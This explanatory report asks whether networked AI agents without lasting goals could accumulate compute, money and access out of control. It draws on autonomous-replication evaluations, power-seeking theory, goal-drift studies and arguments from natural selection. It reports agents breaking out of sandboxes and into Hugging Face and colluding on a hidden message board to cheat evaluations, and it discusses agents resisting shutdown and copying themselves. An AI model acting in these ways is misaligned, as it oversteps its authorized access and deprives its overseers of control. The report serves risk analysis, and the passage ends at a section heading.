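# Can networked AI agents without stable goals accumulate resources out of control?

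## What the question asks

An AI agent is a language model (an AI model trained to predict text) that runs in a loop with software tools to act on a computer over many steps. People and companies use agents mostly for small, separate jobs, such as fixing a bug in a program or answering a customer's email. Many agents have internet access, and many can affect one another. Researchers disagree about whether a large population of agents could keep gaining computing power, money and access to other people's systems when no person wants this and the agents share no lasting goal.

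Suppose several thousand agents work for several hundred owners, each on a separate job. One finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to finish sooner. Another, finding its server slow, starts a second one and leaves it running after the job is done. Others leave notes on where to find spare machines, which later agents read. After some months the agents hold machines and credentials (the passwords and keys that open accounts) that nobody meant them to have, and the total is still rising. Could this process sustain itself, and could people stop it once they noticed?

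In this report, "resources" means compute (processing power), money, and access, meaning accounts, credentials and control of machines. An agent can often convert one kind into another. It can rent compute with money or use compute to do paid work, and access to an account may give it both.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. In a chatbot, it answers a person's question and then does nothing until the person writes again. An agent needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and keeps running it in a loop.

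*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop for four agents built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, a text that states a goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes an action. The scaffold reads the action and carries it out, for example by running a command or using a web browser. It then adds the action and the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer or a stopping condition ends the run.

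In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport calls the explanation of agent "swarms" relatively mundane, since each member is a fairly simple program around a model. This is a useful corrective to the more lurid newspaper accounts, but it doesn't settle whether agents can accumulate resources out of control, because computer worms are also simple programs and can still spread out of control.

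An agent's objective is text in its prompt, apart from any tendencies the model acquired in training. The model rereads that text at every step, along with everything added since. Adding to, shortening or rewording this text can therefore change what the agent does next, and other agents are one source of such changes.

Agents can communicate by direct message. Three of the four agents in the 2023 tests could hand part of a job to a new subagent and exchange messages with it. The subagent began with a blank history, so it had only the information in the message, which often left out essentials such as account credentials. Agents can also communicate less directly, through shared storage. According to its prompt, the simplest agent could read plans that earlier runs had left in files on the server and write instructions there for later runs. This lets an agent influence another that starts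 after its own run has ended.

Shared services connect agents that nobody set up to work together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) used an unsanctioned message board during the incident. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the board was on a shared service for storing software. Networked agents are agents that can affect one another by any of these routes, with or without a central planner.

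### Four meanings of "without stable goals"

A stable goal is an objective that keeps steering behavior across time, contexts and copies of an agent. Agents can lack one in several ways, and the answer to the question can depend on which way.

*No goal* is the simplest case. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human action, carries out its instructions without representing any outcome it is trying to bring about. Language models make this category less clear, because a worm can now contain one. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School describes a self-copying agent as "more a worm with a planner attached". If the planner is instructed to spread, the program has a goal, at least for the length of the job. If the planner only solves technical problems as they come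 up, and code outside it handles the copying, the program is much closer to an ordinary worm.

*Task goals* end when the job ends. Until then, an agent may seek resources as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps it reach another goal. A faster server, for example, helps with nearly any job. Growth can continue after the run ends only if something outlasts the run, such as a machine left on or a note in a shared file. The 2023 tests do not isolate agents that have only task goals. In the prompt for the simplest agent, the testers included a current task but also a lasting "ultimate goal", which was to "gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible".

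When agents have *conflicting goals*, each may have a stable objective while the population as a whole has none. For example, two shops might use agents to set prices. If one agent rents more compute to react faster than the other, and the other does the same, their total compute grows even though neither agent's objective includes acquiring compute. Conflict can also limit growth, because agents with opposed objectives may take resources from each other or report each other's misuse.

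*Drifting goals* change while agents pursue them. Kinniment and colleagues recorded a small example in a test of phishing, which means tricking someone into giving up login details. The agent had to obtain those of a student who had agreed to take part. When it delegated the background research, it left out the student's university, so the research covered a different person with the same name, and the agent based its email on that person. No one had altered the objective, but it lost a detail as it passed from one prompt to the next. After thousands of such handovers, the last agent could be pursuing a goal its owner would not recognize.

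An argument may hold for one of these cases and fail for another. For example, the observation that agents stop acquiring resources once their task is done applies to agents with task goals, but not to a worm, which has no task to finish. Likewise, evidence that worms spread does not show that agents with task goals would. A real population may also fit several cases at once, for example when agents with task goals hand work to each other and the tasks gradually change.

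### When acquisition counts as runaway

Runaway acquisition is growth in resources that leads to further growth, that nobody intended, and that is hard to stop.

A population of agents passes the feedback test if its resources compound. Let R be the resources it holds. Each week the agents use R to add a share g of it, and they lose a share l because money runs out, accounts expire or owners take machines back. The next week they hold R × (1 + g − l), so their holdings compound if g is larger than l. At a net gain of 10 percent a week, the holdings double in a little over seven weeks and reach about 140 times their starting size in a year. At a net loss of 5 percent a week, about 7 percent remains after a year. Agents that pick up a fixed number of accounts each week, whatever they already hold, do not pass, even if the count becomes large.

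The intention test is whether someone wanted the growth itself. A criminal may build a botnet, a set of compromised machines under common direction, that grows at a compounding rate and is hard to shut down, but this growth is intended because the criminal wanted it. If a program spreads far beyond what its author wanted, the excess counts as unintended.

How hard growth is to stop depends on who would have to act and whether what they miss can grow back. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that the risks of autonomous replication "may be especially difficult to reverse if they occur". Anthropic says in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) that a replicator on such devices "would be challenging to shut down".

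Runaway acquisition is a narrower idea than the more familiar one of losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from authorized constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, limit or undo unintended outcomes. Under this definition, the outcomes must be unintended and hard to stop, but nothing has to grow, so a single system that wrecked a power station beyond repair would qualify without acquiring anything.

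The following invented case fails because it passes only the intention test. A firm runs 500 agents to process invoices. Each agent opens one new storage account a month and never closes the old ones, so after a year the firm has 6,000 accounts it did not know about. Nobody intended this, and it is a security problem. But having one account does not help an agent open the next, and the growth ends when an administrator blocks the agents from opening more.

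Suppose several hundred small businesses have agents that sell services to one another on an open market. The owners tell their agents to clear their order queues quickly and let them spend part of their earnings on compute. With more compute, an agent clears more orders and earns more money, which it uses to rent more compute. Each owner sees a slightly larger bill and slightly larger earnings. Nobody intended the overall growth, but the total compute rented doubles every few months and crowds other customers out of the data centers. If one owner switches off an agent, its orders move to the others within hours, so hundreds of owners in several countries would have to act together to stop the growth. This case passes all three tests, although no agent has broken into anything or copied itself, and each has only a task goal.

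### Where the question came from

The question descends from a concept that the evaluators now called METR, then ARC Evals, introduced in 2023: autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from crime online
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional compute
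- set itself up on fresh machines, with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its scaffold, and improve itself
- notice that a plan is not working and try a different one

They deliberately did not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative after somebody else had leaked or stolen the weights. Later researchers used different criteria. The four parts of RepliBench, a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, cover obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying onto new compute, and persisting there. Anthropic's version, as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes it, emphasizes attack more, and includes exploiting software flaws and deceiving humans as well as accumulating resources.

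All of these definitions include acquiring resources, and researchers worried about scale from the start. Kinniment and colleagues asked what a system might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could spend money to make more copies. The agents they tested in 2023 could complete only the easiest of twelve tasks. *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* (Wright, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic judged one downloadable model already capable of replicating from end to end, though the company still called "a full rogue replicator" theoretical.

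ARA differs from the question about networked agents because it concerns one system and its copies, whereas the agents in the market example are unrelated and never multiply. It also differs because it covers only what a system is able to do. When a model in the 2023 tests refused a step, the human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, and the run continued. Overseers did this ten times in the phishing test, for about 6 percent of the agent's actions. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if left alone.

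In October 2026, Oliver Sourbut, a co-author of RepliBench, sorted the resulting vocabulary into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration (*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, 2026). Breaking in is gaining unauthorized access to somebody's system by technical means or trickery, as human criminals have long done. Breaking out is getting past the controls meant to contain the AI system itself. The Hugging Face incident involved both, since the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and also compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Full escape refers to an AI system that keeps running beyond its developer's reach, and insider infiltration to one that works against an organization from a trusted position inside it. Sourbut judged that only breaking in and breaking out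 had happened, and that the other two were still hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

An agent that breaks into a system or out of one gains access once. This becomes runaway acquisition only if that access helps the agent gain more, and the market example shows that runaway growth can happen without a break-in. Full escape is most directly relevant to whether anyone could stop the growth. Sourbut sets aside why AI systems go rogue, which is what much of the disagreement about agents without stable goals is about.

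### Where the views part

One dispute is whether agents need a lasting goal to keep accumulating resources after each task is done. If they do, a break-in by agents with only task goals is a serious failure, but it ends with the task. If natural selection among copies or the pressure of ordinary assignments can also sustain accumulation, the same break-in is a small example of something that could continue after the task ends.

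People also disagree about whether agents can obtain resources, copy themselves and cope with obstacles outside a simplified test. Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's bug bounty program, criticized Anthropic's October findings because the researchers had handled some of the hard steps for the models. Whether agents acquire resources without being told to is a separate question, since a model that reliably copies itself on request may never do so otherwise.

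The final point of difference is whether the growth would last. Even agents that can acquire resources, and do so unprompted, have to gain them faster than they lose them to bills, expired accounts and defenders. In the arithmetic above, g has to stay larger than l even after people start trying to raise l.

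## The view that runaway acquisition needs a lasting goal

The most reassuring answer is that resources accumulate only where something persistently wants them. Agents with short, unrelated jobs may leave stray servers and forgotten passwords behind, but on this view nothing uses one server to get the next, and the total shrinks when the bills come due. The case for this view rests on an old argument that an agent with a lasting goal would gather resources, and a newer one that agents without such a goal act too inconsistently to do so. It needs both arguments because, even if a lasting goal is enough to cause accumulation, something else might cause it too.

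### Why almost any goal favors resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain drives, including a drive to acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including winning at chess, so a powerful enough robot would break into other machines, copy itself and take resources unless its designers had prevented this. It would also resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off.

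The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. An observer who doesn't know an AI system's final goal can therefore still guess which instrumental goals it will pursue. Bostrom added that more resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that cannot get them cheaply or turn them into anything useful, or for one that competes with others of similar power. These limits matter for agents that pay market prices for compute and share the internet with many rivals.

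Applied to such agents, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal.
2. Money, compute and access make success more likely for nearly any goal.
3. Getting more of them costs less, measured by that goal, than they add.
4. The goal still directs the agent, or its successors, when the resources arrive and for as long as the growth continues (the persistence premise).
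5. No amount already held is enough.

If all five premises hold, the agent keeps acquiring resources. Agents without stable goals fail to meet one of them, the persistence premise. Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation, for instance, starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". An agent has no use for a server that arrives after its goal has ended. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this system because it would delay the delivery.

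But a short task does not always have a natural end. Bostrom imagines an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would have no better use for the resources. A task goal therefore reliably limits acquisition only if something outside the agent ends the task, such as a scaffold with a stopping condition.

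Omohundro and Bostrom both thought that an agent's goal would largely persist without anyone designing it to. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if a language-model agent has a reason to protect its goal, it may have no way to stop others from rewriting its prompt.

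But the goal does not have to stay in one agent. Bostrom foresaw that software agents might swap memories and skills so freely that a population of them would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate individuals. He suggested that survival would then partly mean the continuation of goals. This makes the persistence premise easier to satisfy in a network, since each agent can be short-lived if it passes the same objective to the next. The garbled handover in the 2023 phishing test suggests that agents do not always pass on objectives intact.

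### A theorem about keeping options open

For about a decade, this argument relied on examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) then formalized part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can pick any one of three others. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, say uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows the rewards and wants the highest. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is the better choice in three cases out of four. This is because it leads to more outcomes, not because the agent was given a preference for keeping its options open.

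The result follows from counting the ways to assign rewards, so it does not depend on chance. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 is behind the left door in 6 of these and behind the right door in 18. Turner and colleagues prove the general version by swapping rewards. Whenever an assignment favors the smaller group of outcomes, exchanging the smaller group's rewards with those of a matching part of the larger group produces an assignment that favors the larger group. At least as many assignments therefore favor the larger group as favor the smaller one.

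Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, this is 1/2 behind the left door and 3/4 behind the right, because the best of three draws between 0 and 1 averages 3/4. Shutdown resembles the left door because it is a single outcome with nothing after it. They conclude that, in many environments, an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run would avoid shutdown under most reward functions.

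The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe in full, a single reward function for the whole run, and an agent that acts optimally. Its conclusion is about the options available to the agent. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense when they value the distant future almost as much as the present. They acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers do not choose rewards at random.

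The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner's website, turntrout, has a smaller version of the two doors, in which an agent can take candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Waiting is best for two-thirds of reward functions if the agent gives the future a great deal of weight, but for only half if it considers just the next step. In another example, the agent gives each turn only 12 percent of the weight of the turn before, and high rewards are more common than low ones. A dead end is then the best choice about 91 percent of the time, even though the other path leads to a further choice.

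Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extended the result from optimal policies to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers. These are all retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as a reward function, redirects them to different outcomes. According to a later post on turntrout, the result covers even an agent that samples a few plans at random and takes the best one. A language-model agent looks retargetable too, since a new goal in the prompt redirects the same model. In the same post, Turner calls the focus on optimal policies misleading and faults the original paper for treating reward as the thing a trained system aims at.

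The theorem does not cover an agent whose goal changes at every step. An optimal policy scores highest on a single reward function from beginning to end. If the reward function changes after each move, the path has no single score to compare with other paths' scores.

In the two-door example, suppose the agent knows that its goal will change before it enters the room on the right, so its later choice among the three outcomes will be unrelated to its present rewards. The right door is then worth the average of the three rewards instead of the best of them. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average beats the left door's reward exactly half the time, so keeping options open no longer gives the agent an advantage.

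An agent that does not expect its goal to change still takes the right door three times out of four, to serve a goal it is about to lose. An agent that plans as though its current objective will last could keep gathering options, and perhaps resources, however often the objective changes. Unstable goals therefore remove the incentive for agents that anticipate the change or look only one step ahead, but they do not obviously remove it for others.

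### Gallow's criticism

Gallow's main objection is to an earlier step in the argument, and it applies even to a perfectly rational agent with a lasting goal. Bostrom infers from the usefulness of resources that agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow thinks this inference fails because resources can be useful to have but not worth trying to get. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and would probably fail.

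Gallow tests what rationality alone implies by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much Sia wants it. The scores are treated as random, independent of one another, and symmetric around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, because each set of desires that favors one action has an equally probable mirror image that favors the other. For example, Sia is as likely to prefer leaving a data center alone as seizing it.

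Gallow does find that Sia is weakly biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The bias towards keeping desires gives some support to Bostrom's claim that goals would tend to persist. The bias towards more choices appears in a game in which Sia can either take today's prize and stop, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are many prizes, Sia will almost certainly wait on the first day, because only one prize is available that day.

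Gallow denies that this bias towards options that lead to more choices is a bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again after each round it survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so the bias favors it despite the risk of death. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternative" with "likely". A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

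The best reply is that a model of a one-off decision cannot represent what makes resources useful. Money, for example, is valuable because its owner can spend it later. Once decisions follow one another, the bias towards more choices that Gallow identifies is much the same result as the two doors, and money and compute are about the best means an agent has of keeping its future options open. This reply seems right when resources are easy and safe to get, but when they are not, Gallow's point about the drawbacks of acquiring them still stands. The roulette example also shows that counting choices is an imperfect way to measure power.

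The exchange between Gallow and Turner supports the reassuring view that agents without stable goals won't accumulate resources out of control. Both find a general reason to keep options open only when an agent faces a series of decisions and cares now about how the later ones will turn out.

### Whether wandering agents waste what they gain

An agent that does not foresee that its goals will change may still gather resources for each goal in turn. According to the incoherence argument, it will then waste them, because sustained acquisition takes many steps in the same direction. An agent has to earn money, save it, spend it on compute, keep the compute running and find paying work for it. If its goals change along the way, it may close an account it just opened or spend its savings on the new project.

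Even a slight, steady bias toward gaining resources would be enough for an agent to accumulate them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 steps, each of which adds or removes one unit of resources. If every step adds, the agent ends 10,000 units ahead. If each step is a coin toss, it typically ends about 100 units from where it started, and is as likely to be behind as ahead. But if 51 percent of the steps add, the expected gain is 200 units. This gain grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

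In Omohundro's extreme example of wandering, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis travels in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off. Other agents can exploit such preferences by offering a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose the person money. Omohundro expected these losses to push agents to become more consistent over time. Through such trades, one agent in a network may also collect what another wastes, so waste by individuals does not guarantee that the network's total resources fall.

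The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) expected the opposite trend. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint on behavior, and he argued that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. His evidence included a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are based on impressions, and an entity that does many different things may look incoherent simply because it has more opportunities to be inconsistent.

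Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. They generally gave a model each problem at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, which comes from being wrong in the same way each time, and variance, which comes from answers that scatter:

error = bias² + variance

They measure incoherence as the share of error due to variance. A model that gives the same wrong answer all 30 times scores 0, and one whose errors follow no pattern scores 1. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. The problems included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave.

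Incoherence rose with run length in every setting. Longer runs tend to occur on harder problems, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same problem. Runs with more reasoning or more actions than the median were substantially more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

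In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that larger models improved more at identifying the goal than at pursuing it consistently. Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to testing goal pursuit, and it supports the incoherence argument.

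Averaging several answers to the same question also reduces incoherence. The researchers tested up to 32 answers and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged. An agent that acts on real systems can seldom use this method directly, because it cannot undo a purchase or a deleted file and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

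The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the share of error due to variance reveals little about a model's goals. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as highly incoherent even though it is almost never wrong, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The objection is sound, because accumulation depends on how often an agent strays from its task over a long job, and the larger models made fewer errors overall. The main tasks also had known correct answers, which the researchers needed to measure bias, so the results do not show whether an agent would stick to an open-ended aim such as making money.

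Experiments on goal drift address that question more directly. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions. The agents then either met competing goals in their environment or spent time on a different goal as a means to the assigned one. The researchers scored how far the agents' later choices departed from a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when they faced pressure from the environment against the assigned goal. Agents of different capability also differed widely in how well they kept to that goal. Further tests linked the drift to pattern-matching, as agents became more prone to continue the patterns in their history as it grew longer.

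Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that Backlund and Petersson built in 2025, provides stronger evidence that long runs go wrong. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up to the 2025 drift experiments, reports that even capable models could fail catastrophically in this simulation over deployments of more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It also concludes that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. The vending-machine test is directly relevant to acquisition because an agent that cannot keep a small simulated business going is unlikely to finance its own growth.

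Drift can also favour one direction. The incoherence argument is strongest when an agent's departures from its goal are random and cancel out. Arike and colleagues deliberately included cases in which an agent had first pursued something else as a means to its goal. Pattern-matching could make the agent continue with the means after the reason for it had gone. If the means was earning money or renting compute, the agent would drift towards accumulating resources. In the 10,000-step example, a bias of one percentage point was enough to produce such a drift.

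A process outside the agents could also drive acquisition, even if the agents have no lasting goals. For example, people or programs might make more copies of the agents that happen to gain resources than of the others. Computer worms already spread without having goals.

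## The view that natural selection can take the place of a goal

Natural selection, acting from outside the agents, could take the place of a lasting goal. Suppose agents differ in how much compute or money they end up holding, and those that hold more leave more copies. Later populations will then consist increasingly of agents that gather resources, even if each agent loses its objective at the end of every job. The persistence premise no longer matters, because the traits that copies share persist from one generation to the next.

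### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- individuals differ from one another (variation)
- different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal reproduction)
- offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they reproduce (inheritance)

A population evolves as long as it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. The conditions also do not require scarcity. Selection acts on two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided one divides faster than the other.

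Whether AI agents meet the conditions depends on which part of an agent a new copy inherits from the old one. That part could be the model's weights, the scaffold code, or the text files that hold a persona and its memories.

Weights can be copied almost perfectly, so inheritance is strong, but new variants appear only when someone trains a copy further or merges it with another model. Weights are also large. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a forum post about persistent personal agents, puts a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte.

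Scaffold code is far smaller, and programmers change it all the time. When the post appeared, OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal agents, had about 51,000 forks (separate copies that other people can modify). So there is a lot of variation, but people mostly choose which version to install.

An agent's text files vary more easily than its other parts. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an OpenClaw agent reads a file describing its personality, values and style at the start of every session, and keeps another file of long-term memories. The files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and the agent can add to them. An added sentence works as a mutation, since every later copy of the file will contain it. But the same text can produce different behavior, because the model that reads it may change and the agent may drift during a long run.

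Unequal reproduction is the hardest condition to judge. People copy some agents more than others, which satisfies Lewontin's wording. But for selection to produce accumulation, holding more resources must itself lead to more copies. An agent that leaves a spare server running gains no descendants from it unless a copy of the agent ends up there. If a company duplicates whichever agent draws the fewest complaints, selection favors agents that avoid complaints, and hoarding spreads among them only by accident.

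### Two variants that aim at nothing

For example, two versions of an agent's text files might each start with 100 running copies. Suppose the number of copies of the first grows by 20% a week, because one line in it happens to result in more copies, and the number of copies of the second grows by 10%. After 52 weeks there would be about 1.3 million copies of the first and 14,000 of the second, a ratio of (1.2 / 1.1)⁵², or about 92 to 1, even though neither version has a goal.

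This changes each version's share of the population, whether or not the total grows. If there is room for only 200 agents, the same advantage leaves about 198 of the first version and 2 of the second. If the weekly multipliers are 0.9 and 0.825, the ratio after a year is again about 92 to 1, but 100,000 copies of each have shrunk to about 420 and 5. Selection determines which agents make up the population, but how large it can become depends on free resources, meaning compute that the copies can find unused, pay for or take.

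Copying errors can cancel the advantage. Suppose a tenth of the first version's copies lose the useful line each week, perhaps because agents shorten their notes. The number of copies that keep it then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 a week, which is less than the slower version's 1.1, so the slower version takes over. The garbled handover in the 2023 phishing test was an error of this kind. Selection can therefore replace a stable goal only if the feature that helps agents spread survives copying, though their objectives may change daily.

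### Parasites in a computer's memory

A small digital world called Tierra shows how much selection can do with programs that have no goals. The biologist Thomas Ray (1991) began with hand-written programs that could already copy themselves. The programs competed for processor time and memory, which Ray compared to energy and material in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Random changes to the memory mutated the programs, and once the memory was full, a routine called the reaper removed old or defective programs to make room.

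Parasites soon evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves instead of carrying all the necessary code. Hosts that were immune to the parasites then became more common, and something like an arms race followed. Ray had not written a rule that rewarded exploitation, but programs that exploited their neighbors left more copies.

Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce exploitation in software, but the evidence concerns how programs divide a fixed amount of memory. *Digital Darwinism* (University of Delaware Messenger, 1992) describes the programs' whole world as a memory block of 60,000 instructions, so a program could gain space only by taking it from another. The programs also could not leave, because they ran only on a virtual computer with its own machine language, which served as a containment facility, according to Ars Electronica's description of the project.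 Agents on the internet face no such fixed limit, but they have to find or pay for each additional machine.

### Breeding and running wild

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that commercial AI will meet Lewontin's conditions and that the most influential agents will probably be selfish as a result. He calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense.

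Hendrycks describes natural selection acting on AI agents through competition between companies. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only to avoid getting caught. When breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices, the second agent does better, and other companies copy its design. Companies also stop checking agents that have worked well for months, and give them bank accounts and control over other agents. Hendrycks expects power-seeking to spread in the same way, because agents with more influence get better results. The agents don't have to copy themselves, since imitation by a competitor counts as inheritance. An agent may even spread merely by appearing useful.

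The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and that populations meeting them can evolve in very different ways. In typical natural selection, small changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose and borrow features from unrelated systems, so lines of descent merge. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, where harsh competition can produce gentle animals if a breeder lets only the gentlest dogs reproduce. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

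The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which a language model writes new versions of coding agents, is a clear case of breeding. Its agents vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates. But as Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores on coding tests that people chose.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but found it much less reassuring. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that no single breeder is in charge when anyone can download and modify a model, because users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central direction. Breeders with different tastes select for different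 traits, so they are less likely to all produce the same selfish type.

This answer works only if the people choosing which agents to copy want different things, and nearly all owners of commercial agents want money. If thousands of owners separately keep the agents that earn the most and replace the rest, they are all selecting for acquisition. They choose their own agents deliberately, but none of them intends the combined growth. Human control over copying is therefore reassuring only if people select for something other than acquisition.

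Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk yield, which don't weaken human control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which control depends on. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak for agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent may hold its owner's passwords.

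In the later *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can test only the outward behavior of a complex system, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite self-copying experiments as a sign that uncontrolled evolution may be near, though they acknowledge that evolution did not produce the ability to self-copy. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either, and that a deployed model does not spread further by deceiving people.

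Boudry thinks that selfish drives would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve. That may be true if selection has to build a drive from nothing, but language models have already learned from human writing how people earn money, bargain and get around rules. Selection would only have to make the instructions that draw on these abilities more common, which took 52 rounds of copying in the two-variant example.

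Both sides expect feral agents to be hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect countermeasures to antibiotics, because the agents that survive are those best able to evade them. Boudry agrees, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither wins permanently. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

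Evaluators could check directly whether a system is able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they look for five properties:

- the system can start new instances of itself
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
- something alters what persists, such as rewriting or further training
- rewards, markets or attempts at removal favor some versions over others
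- the agents can reach outside systems, such as browsers and cloud services

The first four restate Lewontin's conditions for software. The fifth bears on whether the population can find anything to grow on.

### Agents that copy only their text files

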